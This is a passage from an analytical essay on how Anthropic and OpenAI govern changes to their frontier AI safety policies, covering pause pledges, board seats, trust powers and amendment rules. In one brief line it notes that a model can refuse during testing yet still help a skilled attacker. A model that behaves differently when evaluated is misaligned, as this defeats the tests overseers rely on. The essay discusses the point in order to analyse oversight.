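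These reasons do not all support dropping the pledge. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, and it reported that ASL-3 had been feasible at a reasonable cost. So the old rule still worked inside the company, although ambiguity weakened Anthropic's case to other developers and governments. That is a reason to try a different way of persuading them. The argument that some of the promised security is impossible to achieve is stronger. A company that makes such a promise will eventually have to stop for good, break the promise or reinterpret it, and replacing it openly is better than breaking it quietly. But that argument applies only to the highest levels, which Anthropic had not reached when it made the change.

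### When rivals create a duty to pause

Earlier versions of the policy required Anthropic to hold back by default, but a footnote let it lower its safeguards if rivals lacked similar ones. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has had a duty to hold back only if the competitive situation meets conditions set out in an appendix. The first two conditions apply to "highly capable" models, which are those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

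| Situation | Evidence needed | Anthropic's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close | Clear evidence | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that strong argument | Strong evidence | Match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can |
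| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close behind and its safeguards are weak | – | No duty to delay |

The situation in the last row follows from the rows above, but the appendix does not list it. The collective-action argument also describes this situation, so the omission is deliberate. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover.

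The duty in the second row stops applying if even one competitor is careless, because its condition covers all competitors. The duty in the first row applies only with a large lead, which seems to be rare. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei, in his November essay, described American frontier developers as rarely more than a few months apart. The article also counts four new frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November.

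The new policy also favours going ahead when executives are uncertain. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgement. Since a duty to delay applies only when there is clear or strong evidence, an honest executive who is unsure about a rival's progress or safeguards would usually conclude that there is no such duty. Under the old pledge, an executive who was unsure whether Anthropic's own safeguards were adequate had reason to wait.

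### The dispute over the missing pledge

In October, eight months after the change, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of Anthropic's actions that he thought called its purpose into question, including version 3.0's abandonment of unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied with his own list, which included the company's support for California's SB 53, its aggressive filtering of biological questions, the delayed release of its Mythos model and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, discusses both lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He agrees that the decisions Amodei listed were costly, but thinks other pressures forced Anthropic into several of them.

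Calvin slightly overstates the change, because Anthropic is still committed to delaying when it has a clear lead. But Amodei's examples mostly show a company choosing to give something up, and Calvin's complaint about version 3.0 is about what Anthropic must do when it would rather not. A good record of voluntary restraint makes a binding rule less urgent if the same people stay in charge and commercial pressure does not grow much, but it cannot replace the rule for someone who doubts either condition.

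In his November essay, Amodei wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and offered a kind of pledge, that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The company alone would decide whether its belief had changed, and no threshold or deadline would require it to reconsider.

A deeper disagreement is over whether rivals would carry on regardless of what Anthropic does. Amodei defends the company's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices spread because other developers want the same staff and customers. He accepts that this works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example draws others into racing towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even the best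 current practice woefully inadequate.

If Mowshowitz is right, the collective-action argument understates the value of a pause because it treats other developers' speed as fixed, when part of that speed is a response to Anthropic. It is hard to know how large that part is. Google and OpenAI have plenty of their own reasons to move fast, and a pause by one of three or four leading companies might change little. But Anthropic relies on its influence over rivals to justify being at the frontier, yet assumes it has rather little when explaining why it cannot promise to stop. Both claims could be true if a company influences its rivals' safety practices more easily than their pace, though Amodei's remark about acceleration suggests that it affects their pace too.

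### A threshold met without a new version

In November 2026 Anthropic tightened its practice without publishing a new version of the policy. Cotra and Zinner both wrote about the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic had revised in April and again in July. Anthropic would meet this threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company were to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation. The July revision narrowed the second condition so that the threshold would not count as crossed if other factors kept the overall rate of progress constant or lowered it, even if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be.

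Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it disclosed its position in filings with the American securities regulator. On 2 November it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had done so, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The public learned of this reading of the policy, probably the most important that year, through an amendment to a prospectus. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

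Outsiders had interpreted the same wording differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, one week after the July revision took effect, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low. Anthropic's public report in August had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". Zinner reports that METR calculated from the unredacted version that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought the public report understated the speed-up. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July. Cotra, who had no access to the unredacted report and spoke only for herself, read METR's findings as showing that it now had.

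The July revision may or may not have delayed the finding. Anthropic said that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize", and companies often discover a definition's flaws only when they try to apply it. But they also try hardest to apply a definition when they are close to meeting it. Anthropic rewrote this threshold about four months before declaring that it had been met, much as it had narrowed the insider rule in the month when ASL-3 came into use.

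The declaration triggered the plans in the company column, one of which, the work on finding jailbreaks, Anthropic had already completed in October. The stronger duties, including the competitor clauses and the compulsory outside review of heavily redacted reports, apply only if Anthropic has a highly capable model. Anthropic based its November finding on future models and an overall trend. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. It could therefore maintain that it had met the threshold even though no existing model was highly capable. The Responsible Scaling Officer decides such questions of interpretation, and the policy provides no appeal.

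Anthropic took its firmest steps outside the policy. By the end of November it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. It had also barred any new model that advances the frontier from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Freedom Bunker reported both measures and said Anthropic would extend the training delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei called such actions voluntary and wrote that the company hoped "to formalize [them] over time".

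None of this required an amendment. The policy sets a minimum that executives can exceed freely, but the board must approve a new text before they can go below it. In practice, the amendment rule therefore makes loosening somewhat slower than tightening, which is what someone worried about safety would want. However, executives can drop a measure they adopted on their own authority as quickly as they adopted it. Until Anthropic writes the 14-day rule into its policy, neither the board nor the trust has a formal right to be consulted before executives drop it.

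Further changes may follow. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, promising on 5 November to report within weeks on Anthropic's compliance with its policy and on further safety measures.

### Powers the board could take back

The trust has gained powers since February, although it still has no vote on the policy. Under version 3.4, it receives regular briefings and every finished Risk Report, along with the internal criticism of that report. It can require an outside review of all or part of a report, even if no model counts as highly capable.

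The chief executive and the safety officer normally approve a Risk Report without needing approval from the trust or the board, then tell the trustees and directors what they have decided. The exception for reports that rely heavily on comparison with rivals makes sense, because executives under competitive pressure will find that argument attractive. But they can avoid needing the trust's approval by basing the decision on something else, such as a finding that the absolute risk is low enough to justify going ahead. The policy also does not say who decides whether the comparison played a "major role".

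The trustees may also have to decide without an outside review. Anthropic sends a report to its outside reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. It says it will try to have the outside review finished first, and may require this later. METR's public review of one section of the August report appeared in November.

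If the trustees refused to approve a report that relied on comparison with rivals, the chief executive and the safety officer could propose an amendment removing the need for the trust's approval. The board could then adopt the amendment after consulting the trustees.

Such a manoeuvre would still be risky for the directors. Employees, reporters and regulators would see the deletion in the changelog and could probably work out the reason. The directors would also be defying the trust, whose power to replace a majority of them may protect it better than anything in the policy. An amendment passed before any quarrel would attract much less attention. A careful reader would eventually find it, though, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a section on policy changes since the previous report, including changes to governance and review.

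The trust's approval rights would be more secure in a document that the board could not change alone, such as the charter or the trust agreement. Anthropic may have had good reasons not to put them there yet. It describes outside review as an experiment, and entrenching an untried procedure can lock in its mistakes. That reason weakens as the company gains experience with the reports.

The policy's changelog records no objection, vote, recommendation or advice from the trust on any of the nine revisions. Anthropic logs what changed in the text and often explains why, but the policy does not require it to publish what the trustees said when it consulted them. The trustees may have supported every change, objected in private and lost, or won concessions before a draft reached the board. Version 3.2, which did little except strengthen the trust, came 64 days after the rewrite that removed the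 pause pledge. That is consistent with such a concession, but equally consistent with executives simply thinking that stronger trustees were a good idea.

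## Anthropic's trust, founders and shareholders: who chooses the directors

Anthropic's board approves every change to the company's safety policy, so the people who choose the directors have an indirect say over it. Anthropic rearranged those people's powers when it sold shares to the public. Fortune (2026) reported that the company filed confidentially for a listing on 1 June 2026. On 26 October it published its prospectus, which describes the company to potential investors. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, the November offering raised a record $81.3 billion, and a separate private placement raised another $26 billion.

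The new shareholders got very little control. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes Anthropic's warning to them that they could not change the outcome of a shareholder vote or a director's election "regardless of how they vote". The seven co-founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose the directors between them.

### Five classes of share

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describe five classes of common stock, which separate votes from financial ownership.

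| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general shareholder matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon, and a public benefit fund | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
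| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Class F consists of a single share, which keeps its 50.1% however many new shares Anthropic issues. The members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can usually decide, and Dario Amodei cannot decide alone. If no majority forms, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Counting some options, the seven also have about 1.7 billion Class A shares between them, worth about $141 billion at the offering price.

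Class T consists of a single share. The trustees vote it as a unit, cannot sell it and receive no income from it. They generally have a vote only on their own directors.

### The seven seats

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the clearest account of the board before the listing. The table compares this account with the arrangement in the prospectus. The last column is based on the assumptions that the investors' old seat passed to shareholders in general and that the seat vacant in October is the one that now has a special condition.

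| Director on 7 October 2026 | Who chose that director | Who fills the seat since the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Common shareholders | Voting shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority |
| Daniela Amodei, president | Common shareholders | Voting shareholders, as above |
| Yasmin Razavi | Preferred shareholders (investors from earlier funding rounds) | Voting shareholders, as above |
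| Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | The trust | The trust |
| Chris Liddell, former White House official | The trust | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis | The trust | The trust |
| Vacant | The trust | The trust, if the board's nominating committee consents |

Press accounts differ on the last row. NPR reports that the trust can appoint four of the seven directors. In the Associated Press account, summarised in Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors and the shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the nominating committee's consent.

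The two accounts are compatible if four seats belong to the trust's class and one of them carries a condition. Mowshowitz, who went through the filing closely, reads it as giving the Class T directors a majority of the board, though one of their seats is "trickier". The more detailed account is therefore probably right. This matters because the trust, acting alone, can hire and fire one director fewer than a majority.

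The founders are expected to control the nominating committee, and Daniela Amodei sits on it. Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to consist of independent directors, but it exempts a "controlled company". Reuters explains that Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect most of the board. The trust's power to elect directors therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee that has a say over the trust's fourth director.

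An empty seventh seat would probably help the founders. Under the charter in force in early October, the chief executive could break a tied board vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If that clause survived the changes Anthropic made for the listing, Dario Amodei could decide a three-to-three vote.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members, Narasimhan and Liddell, were both chosen by the trust. The safety policy's amendment rule names the board and the trust but gives this committee no separate power to approve changes. The committee's members can question a draft before the full board votes and may well influence their colleagues, but they have only two of the seven votes. Under Delaware law, the board could delegate more authority to them.

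### How trustees get their seats, and what they have done with them

Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect their successors. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said this could either help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement a gamble on the character of five people. Because terms are short, the trust's outlook can also shift within a year if a few trustees leave, without any vote by shareholders or the board.

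The trust's membership has already changed a good deal. The early trustees included Paul Christiano, the founder of an AI safety research centre, and Zach Robinson, as TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported in 2023. In January 2026 Anthropic announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, was joining and that Robinson and Kanika Bahl were leaving. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, has since become a trustee. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, chairs the trust. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees without technical training can judge whether executives are honest with them, but they will often need outside reviewers to tell them whether a new capability threshold is weaker than the old one.

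The trustees' main recorded activity is appointing directors. Anthropic created the Class T stock in 2023 and promised, in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The trust's appointees became a majority when Narasimhan was appointed on 14 April 2026, according to Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the trust's influence this year. They lost that majority in May, when Jay Kreps, another of the trust's appointees, resigned. His seat was still vacant on 7 October.

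The board dropped the pause pledge in February, before the trust had appointed a majority of the directors. Version 3.2, which strengthened the trust, came 15 days after the trust had appointed a majority. Version 3.4, which mostly loosened the policy, took effect in July while Kreps's seat was empty. This is the pattern one would expect if the board's make-up affected the policy, but it rests on three revisions, and executives had other reasons for each.

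There is no public record of the trust removing a director. The trust also left a seat empty for more than four months while the chief executive had the tie-breaking vote, in a year when the company repeatedly revised its safety policy. The trustees had a right to fill the seat, and the delay suggests that they did not expect a close vote. They may also have been searching for the right person, or waiting for the listing to settle the new structure.

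### Dissolving the trust

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the trust and published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, described three ways to amend it. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders, or with the directors until the trust gained the power to elect a board majority. A supermajority of stockholders could also amend the trust without the trustees. The lawyers called this third route a failsafe against the trustees' actions, and they made the required supermajority grow over time.

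Outsiders could not check the details because Anthropic did not publish the trust agreement. Under the charter, nobody could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent, so loops concluded that any way of overriding the trustees had to be in the unpublished agreement. An earlier post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

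Others saw the failsafe as an advantage. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Jesse Fried and Reiter, 2026) studied the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic before the listing. Fortune reports that the paper considered Anthropic's the better model and that the key difference was the investors' ability to end the trust. People who worry more about trustees ruining a sound business than about investors abandoning a sound commitment will see this "kill switch" as a strength.

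NPR reports that, since the listing, dissolving the trust has required the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. If the Class F share counted towards that majority, the founders could meet both requirements themselves. But Mowshowitz says the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees", which suggests that the vote excludes the Class F share and includes the employees' Class E shares.

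The change protects the trust from outside investors. They could previously have ended it with a large enough supermajority, but now they cannot do so unless every founder agrees. Google and Amazon cannot normally vote their Class N shares. The trust may be less protected from the founders than before, because if all seven agree, they need only an ordinary majority of the other voters, where they once needed a supermajority. The founders have stayed together since they left OpenAI, so they may count as a single veto player in Tsebelis's sense even though each has a separate veto.

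### Two disputes on a seven-member board

Suppose the executives want to loosen a commitment that the trustees want to keep. Assume that all seven seats are filled, that the founders back the executives, and that any director chosen by one side alone shares that side's view. The chief executive and the safety officer write the new text and consult the trustees, who object. At the board meeting, the two Amodeis and the third director elected by shareholders vote yes, while Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan vote no. The seventh director has the deciding vote, and if it is yes, the looser policy can take effect within days.

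The trustees have little time to prevent this. They can try to persuade the seventh director, and they can replace any of their own three who seems likely to waver, but replacing one only secures a vote they already expected. They cannot tell any director how to vote, and they cannot replace the seventh unless the nominating committee agrees. If the trustees lose the vote, they have to wait for the seventh director to leave or change their mind.

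Suppose the trustees want a tighter policy and the founders oppose it. The policy gives the trustees no right to propose changes, so one of their directors has to ask the board to order a draft. The three directors chosen by the trust alone vote yes, the three elected by shareholders vote no, and the seventh again decides. If the seventh votes yes, staff who report to the chief executive still have to write the text, and the board has to vote again when it is ready. If the executives stall, the same four directors could dismiss the chief executive. The trust cannot do so itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out.

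The founders cannot easily undo a tightening of the safety commitments either. They can replace the three directors whom shareholders elect, but that would not help them, and they cannot remove the seventh director without the trust. They could wait, interpret the new rule narrowly, or try to abolish the trust. The speeds below are estimates.

| Action | Whose agreement it needs | Likely speed | Main cost |
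|---|---|---|---|
| Loosen the policy | The two executives and four directors | Days, once a draft exists | Criticism when the changelog appears |
| Tighten it against the executives' wishes | Four directors, then staff to write the text | Months | An open conflict between board and management |
| Replace a director the trust chose alone | The trustees | Days to remove, months to replace | A lost vote while the seat is empty |
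| Replace the seventh director | The trust and the nominating committee | No limit if they disagree | A possible tie on the board |
| Dismiss the chief executive | Four directors | One meeting | A revolt by staff and investors |
| Dissolve the trust | All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders | Weeks or months | A public break with the company's stated mission |

When each bloc votes together, the seventh director casts the deciding vote in both disputes. If that director likes the existing policy, neither side can change it. If the seat is empty and the old tie-breaking rule still applies, three directors' votes are enough for the executives to loosen the policy but not for the trust's side to tighten it. Even when the seat is filled, loosening the policy takes one decision by people who have a draft ready, while tightening it takes several decisions by people who do not want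 it tightened. Loosening is therefore easier than tightening whenever founders and trustees disagree.

The founders may disagree. Four of them could direct the Class F share against the chief executive and elect different directors to the three shareholder seats. With the trust's support, they could replace the whole board. One founder alone can prevent the trust's dissolution, so trustees who wanted to protect a commitment might do better to win over a single founder than to look for a tougher director.

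### Could the founders and employees neutralise the trust?

Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a fight over whether to delay a very advanced model, the founders and employees might "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". He also pointed to their financial interests. Each co-founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, and the company's 5,300 employees together hold an estimated $232 billion. The share price will react to a costly safety decision, so founders and employees will see how much money it cost them.

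Such an alliance is plausible. Founders and employees hold over $370 billion of a company worth more than $1 trillion. Since the partners' Class N shares normally have no vote, founders and employees could have fairly close to half of the votes even before Class E shares are counted. A few large funds that disliked the delay could supply the remaining votes needed.

However, the alliance would be slow to put together, because Anthropic would have to call a vote, explain in public why it wanted to end its own safeguard, and get seven signatures. A dispute over two months of testing might be over by then. The employees may also be unreliable allies. According to Mowshowitz, they receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Staff who have already given up more of their gains therefore get more votes, and some of them joined Anthropic because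 of its safety commitments.

Tallarita's argument is more convincing about the threat of a vote to abolish the trust than about the vote itself. Trustees who know that the founders could abolish the trust have a reason to object only in the most serious cases, and perhaps to settle even those in private. The founders might therefore never need to call the vote, and outsiders could not tell whether a trust that had never lost a dispute had avoided every one.

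Anthropic defends the design mainly as protection from ordinary shareholders. In the filing, it describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. It also warns that its structure may lead to decisions that hurt the share price. Anthropic says the trust's job is to provide a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe.

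The company also wanted to avoid what happened at OpenAI in 2023, when directors dismissed the chief executive and had to reinstate him within days. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told worried clients and investors that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. OpenAI's directors at the time had no duty to make money for shareholders, whereas Anthropic has a more conventional board, and its trust picks only some of the members. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that stability was important, but she still thought a similar crisis was possible.

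This defence works well against pressure from investors. An investor who wanted Anthropic to drop an expensive safeguard could not elect a director without the founders, and could not remove the trust without all of them. But in February the proposal to drop the pause pledge came from the company's executives, as the amendment rule requires, and no shareholder needed to force it. Because the structure gives the founders more security, Anthropic's commitments are about as firm as the founders' belief in them, with the trust as a partial check if that belief weakens.

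In April Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because the model could find software vulnerabilities. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that the alignment of the trust and the founders had helped them delay the release, but that they had felt they were "leading the pack". The episode is good evidence that both wanted restraint when they had fairly little to lose by it. It doesn't show much about the trust's power, because the founders would presumably have held the model back anyway.

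### When the founders leave

If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without payment. Five of the seven founders would normally have to leave before this could happen, so the founders could keep control for many years. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

The employees' Class E shares expire when the founders' share does. If the Class T share still exists then, the trust keeps its right to appoint directors, and Class A shareholders choose the others. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on. The alliance that Tallarita describes would lose its most important members.

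Anthropic will also stagger the board at that point. Reuters reports that directors will serve three-year terms in three groups of similar size. Companies once widely used staggered boards to discourage hostile takeovers, but large American companies have mostly abandoned them because they make directors less responsive to shareholders.

A staggered board would slow down an outside shareholder who bought a large stake to change the company's policies. Such a shareholder could not win control through elections while the trust still chose a majority of directors, so a staggered board matters most if the trust has lost that power. Anthropic has planned for this case as well. Its directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose, though they would decide what those provisions required of the safety policy. Staggered terms would protect the board equally whether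 it wanted to keep the policy or loosen it.

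## OpenAI: executives decide and a foundation committee oversees

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive, or someone they designate, decides on changes to the framework, and a change stands unless the board reverses it. Anthropic's board has a stronger right, because it must approve a new version of the company's safety policy before it takes effect.

### How the Preparedness Framework divides the work

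The framework covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities, and the ability to speed up AI research. It sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm considerably more dangerous, and OpenAI has committed not to release one until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with Critical capability could create a new kind of threat, so it needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

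Before a release, staff test the model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group judges how capable the model is and whether its safeguards are good enough, then recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, can review decisions and demand reports.

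The advisory group has a fairly weak right to be consulted. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. OpenAI wrote in the framework that leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and that the group cannot "filibuster".

Changes to the framework go through the same steps. The advisory group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year, but does not promise to revise it.

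The committee's power to delay a release comes from outside the framework. OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024 with Sam Altman, the chief executive, as a member. In September 2024 it made the committee independent of management under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and let it delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's safety concerns. This also gives the directors some influence over the framework, since they could delay a model if they thought the rules for it were too weak, but they would have to start a dispute over a particular product to do so.

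### What the board stopped receiving

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, already made leadership the default decision-maker and let the board overrule its decisions. The table compares the amendment rules in that text with those in the April 2025 version and in the separate Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework |
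|---|---|---|---|
| Who may propose a change | The Preparedness team or any other team | Not specified | The advisory group, five named officers or executive leadership |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a designee | The chief executive or a designee | Not specified |
| What directors can do | Reverse the decision | Reverse the decision | Oversee material updates |
| What directors receive | Monthly reports, and relevant documents without asking | "Visibility into processes", and any reports they require | Material updates |
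| Deadline for publishing a change | None | None | 30 days after a material update |

The 2023 arrangements gave directors more information. Under OpenAI (2023), the Preparedness team, which ran the tests, sent its monthly report to both executives and the board. A team that wanted to change the framework had to set out the evidence for and against the change. Leadership also consulted the board before appointing members of the advisory group, and independent third parties were to audit the evaluations.

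None of these provisions appears in the 2025 text in the same form. Directors can still require a report, but they have to know what to ask for. Outside testing now happens only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and that suitable testers are available. The board keeps its right to reverse decisions, but that right is less useful if the board hears about fewer of them.

The 2025 changelog does not disclose this. It lists twelve changes and describes the one on governance as a clarification of the process. It also omits a narrowing of the testing rule. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions of a model that it had fine-tuned (trained further) for a particular kind of misuse. The 2025 text gives fine-tuning as an example of what testers might do if OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

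The changes to the safety rules themselves are harder to classify. In 2023 OpenAI promised to release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, which it would check by rerunning its tests on the safeguarded model. By 2025 it considered this method flawed, presumably because a model can refuse to help during a test but still help a skilled attacker. It now assesses each safeguard separately. This is probably a better way to find weaknesses, but the new requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk leaves more to decision-makers' judgement than a fixed grade did.

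OpenAI also dropped persuasion as a category. In 2023, the Critical level for persuasion covered content that could make almost anyone act against their own interests. OpenAI now handles persuasion through other policies, such as limits on using its products for political campaigning. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it.

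*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter ailabwatch, calls the new version clearly better than the old one, partly because it addresses the risk of misaligned models inside the company. But it also says the new version "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards do not specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. If so, the executives have little need to amend the text, since they can already accept a lower level of confidence under it.

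### Presenting a change and approving it

OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so the company now has two overlapping texts with different amendment rules. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets its threshold for danger at a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage, which is far lower than the Preparedness Framework's threshold. It also covers harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion category OpenAI had dropped 13 months earlier, but OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and has set no tiers for it.

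A change to this document begins with a proposal from the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems or preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel or executive leadership. OpenAI's legal team then runs the process and works out which updates are needed. OpenAI presents material updates to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland "for oversight", and publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update.

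The section headed "Update and approval process" does not name anyone who approves updates. The Irish company appears because it is responsible for OpenAI's compliance in the European Union, and its board oversees systemic risk there. Updates do not require approval from the Irish company or the foundation's committee.

Suppose executives want to weaken a test, and the procedure gives the committee one of two roles.

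| What the committee does | If it must approve the change | If executives present the change |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | The new test applies | The new test applies |
| Splits evenly | The old test stays | The new test applies |
| Runs out of time to study it | The old test stays | The new test applies |
| Objects | The old test stays | The new test applies unless executives give way or someone with the power to reverse them acts |

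Executive decisions and committee oversight lead to the same result only if the committee agrees with the executives. OpenAI doesn't specify whether an update must be presented to the committee before it takes effect. If it is presented afterwards, staff may already have built their work around the new test, and reversing the update would take more work.

A committee that learns of a change can still question executives, raise the matter with the rest of the foundation's board, or use its power over releases. Requiring executives only to present changes also has an advantage when they want a stricter test, because directors cannot delay it by failing to act. The procedure therefore does little to slow changes that loosen or tighten safety commitments.

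OpenAI lets more people propose a change than Anthropic does. For example, a security chief worried about theft could propose a stricter text even if the chief executive had not thought of one. But the officers who can propose changes work for the company's leadership, and none of them can force a decision. OpenAI sends directors only material updates and does not specify who decides what is material. The legal team probably does, which would also let it decide which changes directors see. OpenAI may take up to a month to publish a change after it takes effect, whereas Anthropic promises to publish on or before the day a change takes effect.

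### The foundation and the two attorneys general

The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the top of the group. Until October 2025 the nonprofit's board governed all of OpenAI. The company then reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the foundation received about 26% of it. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

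A 26% stake would not normally be enough to choose a board. The foundation controls the company through a separate right to appoint and remove all its directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, reviewed the restructuring before it went ahead. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum with the company. Besides the foundation's power over directors, OpenAI accepted several conditions:

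- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's committee can require safeguards as well as halt a release.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, and may observe the company's board meetings.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including that chair, must have no seat on the company's board.

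The first condition goes further than the balancing duty of an ordinary public benefit corporation. A director of OpenAI Group who voted to weaken a safeguard to save money would have to explain how the saving served the mission, though Anthropic's defence of its February rewrite suggests that such an explanation would not be very hard to give.

OpenAI cannot withdraw from these undertakings by a board vote alone. Jennings also obtained advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, and an attorney general who hears of a plan in time can threaten to go to court. But OpenAI can rewrite the Preparedness Framework without either attorney general's consent.

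When the restructuring closed, everyone on the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Directors are unlikely to overrule on one board what they accepted on the other, so the two boards were close to being a single veto player in Tsebelis's sense. Two directors who sit only on the foundation's board can ask harder questions, but they are a small minority of its members.

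The restructuring also left the Preparedness Framework out of date. OpenAI wrote the April 2025 text before the foundation and the company had separate roles, and it refers only to the board. It is now unclear whether the foundation's directors or the company's may reverse a decision to amend the framework. This matters little while the two boards share members, but it could matter a great deal if they disagreed.

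### November 2023: a board that could not make its decision last

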